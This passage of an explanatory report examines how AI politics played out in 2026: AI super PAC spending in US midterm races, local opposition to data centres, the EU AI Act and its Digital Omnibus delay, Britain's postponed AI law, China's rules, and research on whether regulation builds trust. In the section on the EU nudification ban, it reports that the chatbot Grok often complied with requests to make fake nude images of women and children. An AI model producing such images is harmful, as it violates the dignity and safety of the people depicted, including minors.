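| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, and Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost the general election |
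| Alabama 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

For South Carolina, White gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won six of the seven general elections in the table, and in the other, in Nebraska, the Republican beat an independent. Groups on both sides of the AI debate lost when they backed Republicans, who did badly nearly everywhere in that election.

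The New York primary avoids that problem, since both leading candidates were Democrats. Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost even though he had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't have to choose between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

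Both networks mostly avoided races that would have tested their influence. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked their spending for The Intercept and described committees changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on the Bores race. White has described similar groups giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns goodwill and improves the groups' record of backing winners. A high success rate in safe seats is therefore not evidence of voters' views.

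Reports of a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" exaggerate AI's part in it. White counts $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio's Senate race. The AI spending she lists in the nine races the industries lost adds up to about $7.1 million, less than a tenth of that $74.7 million.

The industry's campaign could still affect Congress if members fear becoming its next target. The results give them less reason to worry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and a legislator who saw millions spent against Bores in a single primary may be cautious.

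### Did AI decide any votes?

Exit polls asked about data centres, the part of the AI industry that voters know best. More than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% of voters named data centres as the country's most important issue.

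The two figures are compatible, as are the polls on how much AI matters to voters. Someone angry about prices, health care and Trump could also be angry about data centres without changing their vote. Reason argues that data centres and the cost of living overlap as issues, since voters mainly worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and a plurality in the NBC poll put the cost of living first. If so, data centres may have influenced votes that pollsters counted under prices. CBS News (2026) concluded that economic issues had hurt the Republicans.

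Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but that doesn't show that the issue won votes for them. Democrats were already more likely to be opponents. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. If the parties were equally large and everybody voted for their own party, Democrats would still make up

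76 / (76 + 52) = 59%

of the opponents who belong to a party. The exit polls also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

The same problem arises in Ohio. CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed data centres backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, so opponents of data centres could have chosen him for other reasons, such as the economy.

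Some of the evidence comes from groups that want data centres to have mattered. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. That advantage doesn't show that the issue won them votes. But Reason notes that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Democrats couldn't stand out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message.

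### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres has had the clearest effect on policy. Ohio held 21 of the 41 local contests on election day, nearly all of which went against development, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Sunbury, Defiance and two more banned those using over 25 megawatts. These measures bind local officials, whatever their views on the industry. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

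Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, and Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had both courted data centres but began to change course before anyone voted, according to Levy (2026), in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*. In August, Shapiro stopped giving data centre projects priority for construction permits. He also required developers to meet conditions for a tax exemption, such as paying the full cost of their electricity and limiting water use. Abbott told regulators to hold up projects until they had made sure the projects weren't raising Texans' bills, and promised to end the state's tax break.

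This is the best evidence that politicians changed policy because of opinion. Both men were running for re-election, were under attack from opponents on the subject, and reversed a position they had recently held. Party can't explain the pattern, because the pressure came from a Republican in Pennsylvania and a Democrat in Texas. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that in Wisconsin the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a temporary ban on new data centres, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won the governorship. Elliott's *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (2026) describes similar reversals among Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida as polls turned.

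Some of these reversals may also have been sound policy, since electricity costs and water shortages are real problems that a governor might act on without an election. But the timing suggests that the election mattered. Less than a year earlier, leaders of both parties had been competing to attract data centres, even though the centres' heavy power use was already predictable.

Georgia's voters changed party control of the Public Service Commission, the elected five-member body that oversees the state's electricity companies. Democrats won two seats in 2025 special elections, where the effect of data centres on bills had become a central issue, and a third in 2026. The third seat gave them a majority for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

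ABC News reports that of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called by 6 November, 32 supported tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. These are still promises, and most will need legislation. Texas also has a lot of money at stake, as its data centre tax break is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock.

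Culpepper's theory explains the contrast between data centres and AI safety laws fairly well, since business started to lose on data centres once they became a prominent issue. But the two issues differ in more than prominence. Zoning boards and ballot measures give residents a direct vote on a data centre project, while Ohio residents have no vote on whether OpenAI should hire an outside auditor. Residents can also see the burdens a data centre places on them, and nobody nearby depends on the developer for work yet.

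### Opposition to AI or to a building?

Most opponents of data centres give reasons that have little to do with what AI does. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% cited the environment and 15% cited the quality of life nearby, including noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as the main concerns behind the ballot measures. A warehouse or chemical plant that used as much water and power might have met similar resistance.

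Distrust of the companies seems to add to this. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans didn't trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% didn't trust the national government at all on the subject. A resident who believes a developer's promise to pay for its own electricity has less reason to vote against the project. A pollster could separate distrust from dislike of the building by describing the same building to everyone and randomly varying whether the owner was an AI company, a hospital group or a bank.

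The effect on AI development also depends on where the opposition spreads. A ban in one Ohio town may only send a project to the next county, while moratoriums in several large states could slow the growth of computing capacity. Companies have started to offer concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked governments for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told ABC News that the industry should expect the winners to try to keep their promises, and warned that communities could lose tax revenue. The measures Crowley says he is considering for Wisconsin would make developers disclose their water and energy use, win community support before building, and protect residents from the energy costs, but would not restrict what a company does with the AI it trains there.

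## Has public distrust changed AI law outside the United States?

The European Union (EU) gave public distrust as one of its reasons for passing the AI Act, the first broad law on AI. Distrust explains much less about what happened next. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's most demanding rules, although Europeans still told pollsters they wanted AI regulated. British governments have put off an AI law that most of the public supports, while China regulates AI closely even though its people are among the most optimistic in the world about the technology. In all three places, lawmakers have acted fastest after scandals with identifiable victims.

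### Trust as an official aim

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made trust a goal of AI policy in its February 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules that would give citizens the confidence to use AI and companies the legal certainty to develop it. The Commission reasoned that such rules would help AI spread because people won't use what they don't trust. It called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" but cited no survey for that claim.

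The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, cited several surveys about trust. In a survey by the consumer organisation BEUC, about 56% of people in nine EU countries had low trust in authorities to control AI effectively. The software company Tieto found that 12% of Swedes and Finns trusted private companies to handle the ethical dilemmas of AI. The Commission's own survey of companies found that 65% saw citizens' lack of trust as an obstacle to adopting AI. Of the surveys cited, only a 2018 Ipsos poll asked people whether they trusted AI itself.

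None of these surveys tested whether people who distrust AI use it less. The company survey came closest, but it recorded what managers believed about their customers. The Commission also misread it, arguing that distrust hurt small firms most because they have no famous brand to reassure customers. In the survey, between 41% and 43% of small and medium-sized firms said lack of trust was not an obstacle, compared with 34% of large ones. At most 59% of smaller firms therefore called it an obstacle, so the overall figure could reach 65% only if nearly all the firms surveyed were large.

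Americans' use of chatbots has grown since 2024, but their confidence in AI companies has not, which is evidence against the Commission's theory.

The Commission also held a public consultation, which drew more than 1,250 responses. Discrimination by AI was an important concern for 78% of individual citizens, compared with 90% of civil society groups and 89% of large businesses. Even though these citizens had chosen to respond, they were less likely than the organisations to call it important.

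The Commission had reasons to regulate AI besides public distrust. Mistrust was the fifth of six problems in the Impact Assessment, after risks to safety and fundamental rights, weak enforcement and legal uncertainty. The sixth was that member states had begun to act separately. Malta had set up a certification scheme, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and a German commission had proposed five levels of regulation. The Commission based the law on its power to keep the EU a single market, which depends on differences between national rules rather than on public opinion of AI.

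### Can an official make AI trustworthy?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses asylum claims. The company that makes such a system must reduce the system's risks to an "acceptable" level, check that it meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark found on toys and kettles. For many high-risk systems, the company can do this check itself.

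Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the Act treats acceptable risk and trust as the same thing. Experts judge whether a system's risk is acceptable, while trust is an attitude of the people who have to live with the system. People can therefore fear a system that passes every check or trust one that should have failed.

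They argue that the Act faces a problem whichever way trust and risk are connected. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the institutions that manage them, the Act works only if people already trust it and those who enforce it. If people trust a technology because they find its risks acceptable, their own experience of AI will matter more than an expert's judgment. Earlier research supports both explanations.

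Outside auditors might earn more trust than companies that check their own products. But the draft law let companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Laux and colleagues also found that people trust AI more when a human takes part in the decision. A company could exploit that by adding a human who has no effect on the decision.

Their evidence is limited because none of the studies they reviewed on AI in public services had participants from the EU. They were also writing about the 2021 proposal. The final Act added a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions, which partly answers their point that people need a way to hold AI to account.

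*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which certification lets people rely on experts for what they can't check themselves, as most people do with a kettle. The comparison is weaker for hiring software, because a faulty kettle trips a fuse, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The objection doesn't make the Act a bad law. In Lee and See's terms, making systems safer is worthwhile even if nobody's trust changes, though safety alone wouldn't deliver the wider use that the Commission promised.

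### Why the EU postponed its strictest rules

The duties for high-risk systems should have begun in August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect, the first since the Act's adoption, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It changed these dates:

| Rule | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
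| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| Ban on AI that makes fake nude images of real people | none | December 2026 | new rule |

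A year earlier, in July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, Lufthansa and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year suspension, according to Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Until then, most of the lobbying had come from large American technology firms. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that the Polish government had also suggested a pause in June, and that the Czech government wanted at least two years.

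The Commission at first refused a general delay, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. In November 2025, it proposed one.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national bodies that would check them. This was a real problem, because a company told to make its software accurate enough can only guess what that means without a standard. But the companies had made the same argument, so the delay alone can't show whether lawmakers were responding to the missing standards or to the lobbying.

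Late standards can't explain other parts of the amendment. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, but the amendment asks them only to take measures to support that understanding. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some products out of the high-risk category, and moves machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Germany had made the machinery change a key demand, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

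Companies got only part of what they wanted. The delay was shorter than they had asked for, and the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025 as planned. The Parliament had wanted to take products covered by twelve sets of safety rules out of the Act, but national governments agreed to remove only machinery. Negotiators also restored the requirement that companies register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

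There is little sign that public opinion shaped the amendment. The European Commission spent two years gathering evidence and comments before it proposed the AI Act. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* says that the Commission carried out no impact assessment and no adequate public consultation for the amendment, and that more than 133 organisations and experts had urged it not to reopen the law. The Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the change as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive.

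European polls gave politicians no reason to loosen the rules. Most people in the 2024 Eurobarometer wanted AI at work to be carefully managed, and the EU's 2026 Digital Decade survey found that people wanted a regulated approach based on European values, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. But those questions didn't cover when the rules should take effect. Someone who wants strict rules could reasonably accept waiting until the standards exist, and most people probably never heard of the delay.

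### A ban after a scandal

The Commission's November proposal contained no ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Weeks later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. By March 2026 a ban was part of the Parliament's position, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that the Parliament refused any deal without it.

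The ban covers apps sold for undressing people. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if its maker hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them, so it could apply to a general chatbot like Grok. Companies may still develop image generators, and the ban doesn't cover cartoons or images made with the person's consent.

The scandal led to the ban, and the companies' campaign for a delay indirectly gave the Parliament a way to pass it quickly. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption, and a separate law on fake nude images would have had to start from the beginning. Instead, the Parliament added a paragraph to an amendment that governments and companies wanted soon, and the ban became law about seven months after the scandal began.

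It's harder to say what public opinion contributed. Farrant (2026), in *Nearly half of Europeans would back banning Musk's X*, reports a February 2026 YouGov poll of five EU countries in which 47% would have supported banning X from the EU if it kept breaking EU law. The question was about a company, not AI, and it came after the scandal. Politicians didn't need a poll to know that voters object to fake nude pictures of children. That objection is different from general distrust of AI, which had existed for years without producing this ban.

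The Parliament approved the delay and the ban in a single vote, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The result therefore doesn't show how much support each part had. Of the two lead negotiators, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said he was proud that it had fought for the ban.

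### Britain

Britain left the EU before the AI Act, so it had to choose its own approach. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made the Commission's argument that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which will hold back innovation. But it proposed no AI act. Existing regulators would instead apply five general principles in their own fields. The Commission had used the same argument to support a detailed law, which suggests that this belief about trust did little to determine either policy.

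British opinion of AI was getting worse at the time, as American concern jumped. The government has surveyed the public since 2021 through its *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker*. In the third wave, in late summer 2023, more people understood what AI was than a year before, but more also expected it to harm society on balance. "Scary" and "worry" were among the words respondents most often used to describe it. Ministers responded with an international summit on AI safety and a new institute to test advanced models, but not with a law.

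The best evidence on what Britons want comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. They asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 62% chose laws and regulation in late 2022, compared with 72% two years later. The surveys had roughly 4,000 and 3,500 respondents, which puts the margin of error on that change at about 2 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. In the later survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

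The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, the new Labour government promised only to seek "appropriate legislation". In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within a year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they had delayed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The government had not published either bill by the end of 2025.

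Over those years, public support for regulation rose while the British government kept postponing the law it had promised. The reported reasons were relations with Washington, the wish to attract AI companies, and a dispute over whether developers may train models on books and music without permission. The delay probably changed few Britons' votes, so ministers risked little by it.

The same government acted quickly on fake nude images. In 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create them without consent, but the offence had not taken effect when the Grok scandal broke. In January 2026 ministers announced that they would bring it into force and ban nudification tools. Like lawmakers in Brussels and Washington, the government moved against a harm with obvious victims while putting off general rules for AI developers.

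### China

China shows that a government can regulate AI strictly without a distrustful public. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, has issued a series of binding rules with other agencies:

| In force from | What the rules cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend content | Register influential algorithms, and let users turn off personal recommendations |
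| January 2023 | Deepfakes and similar content | Label the content and check users' identities |
| August 2023 | Chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public | Keep to "core socialist values", and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content in general | Add visible labels and hidden marks |

Chinese enthusiasm for AI was already high in the World Risk Poll of 2019, three years before the first of the Chinese rules. The rules therefore can't have been a response to distrust or the cause of the enthusiasm. The usual caution about polls in China applies.

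The main motive for China's AI rules was control of information. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) traces the first set of rules to the Communist Party's worry that news apps, rather than the party, controlled what people read. The government also wants the industry to grow. After companies and scholars commented on the draft rules for generative AI, regulators softened them considerably.

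Public anger did shape one part of the 2022 rules, which requires companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect the workers' pay and rest. In 2020 a magazine had reported that food delivery companies' algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights to meet them, and the article caused an outcry. As with Grok in Europe, officials were dealing with a specific abuse, in a country that was optimistic about AI in general.

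Lundgren and Tallberg also found a mismatch between public opinion and law when they asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, which has detailed national rules, and in Britain and the United States, which have no general national law on AI. Within countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, but trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

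Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people in the seven countries prefer, and that the American one is furthest away. A match between law and opinion doesn't show that one caused the other. Germany was the only EU member in their survey, which they conducted in December 2025, long after the AI Act had passed. The Digital Omnibus has since moved EU law slightly away from the preference for safety they measured.

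### Do rules make people trust AI more?

The 72% of Britons who said laws would make them more comfortable were predicting their own feelings, and the Commission's promise that rules would speed up the use of AI was also a prediction. Researchers have tested more directly, in three ways, whether rules have these effects, and found only limited support.

The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, Paul Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Germans before and after that date. They also ran an experiment that gave randomly chosen people information about the law. Neither method showed any sign that the law had raised trust in the organisations that collect data. The law was about data rather than AI, and it was new, so a longer study might have found more. But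 few laws have had as much publicity, since nearly every website in Europe displayed consent requests that spring.

Experiments with labels are more encouraging. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that a certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect, with trust rising only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

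That second result fits Laux and colleagues' argument that people must trust the Act before it can create trust. It also means that a label may do least for the people it is supposed to reassure. Neither experiment recorded whether people went on to use a labelled product, and people who say they would use one may not do so.

Surveys find a stronger connection between trust in AI and views of the law, but they can't show which influences the other. In 2021, Gillespie and colleagues surveyed five countries and found that the best predictor of trust in AI was the belief that existing laws were adequate. People who feel calm about AI may assume that the law is adequate, as Pew's results from Greece and Brazil suggested.

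A law also can't reassure people who don't know it exists. Cremaschi and colleagues found that Germans' awareness of the planned EU rules in 2023 depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Suppose a quarter of the public knows about a law, and knowing about it raises trust by 10 points. Trust in the whole country would then rise by

0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points

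which a typical poll of 1,000 people could not distinguish from chance.

The parts of the AI Act that ordinary people would notice have only just taken effect. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules could lower trust at first by showing people how much of what they see comes from AI.

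The postponement has created an unusually good chance to test whether the stricter rules raise public trust. They will apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring software from December 2027, and to AI inside products such as toys eight months later. If trust in hiring software rises during those eight months while trust in smart toys does not change, the law will be a likely cause. Pollsters will need to ask Europeans about both kinds of AI before December 2027 to measure the change.
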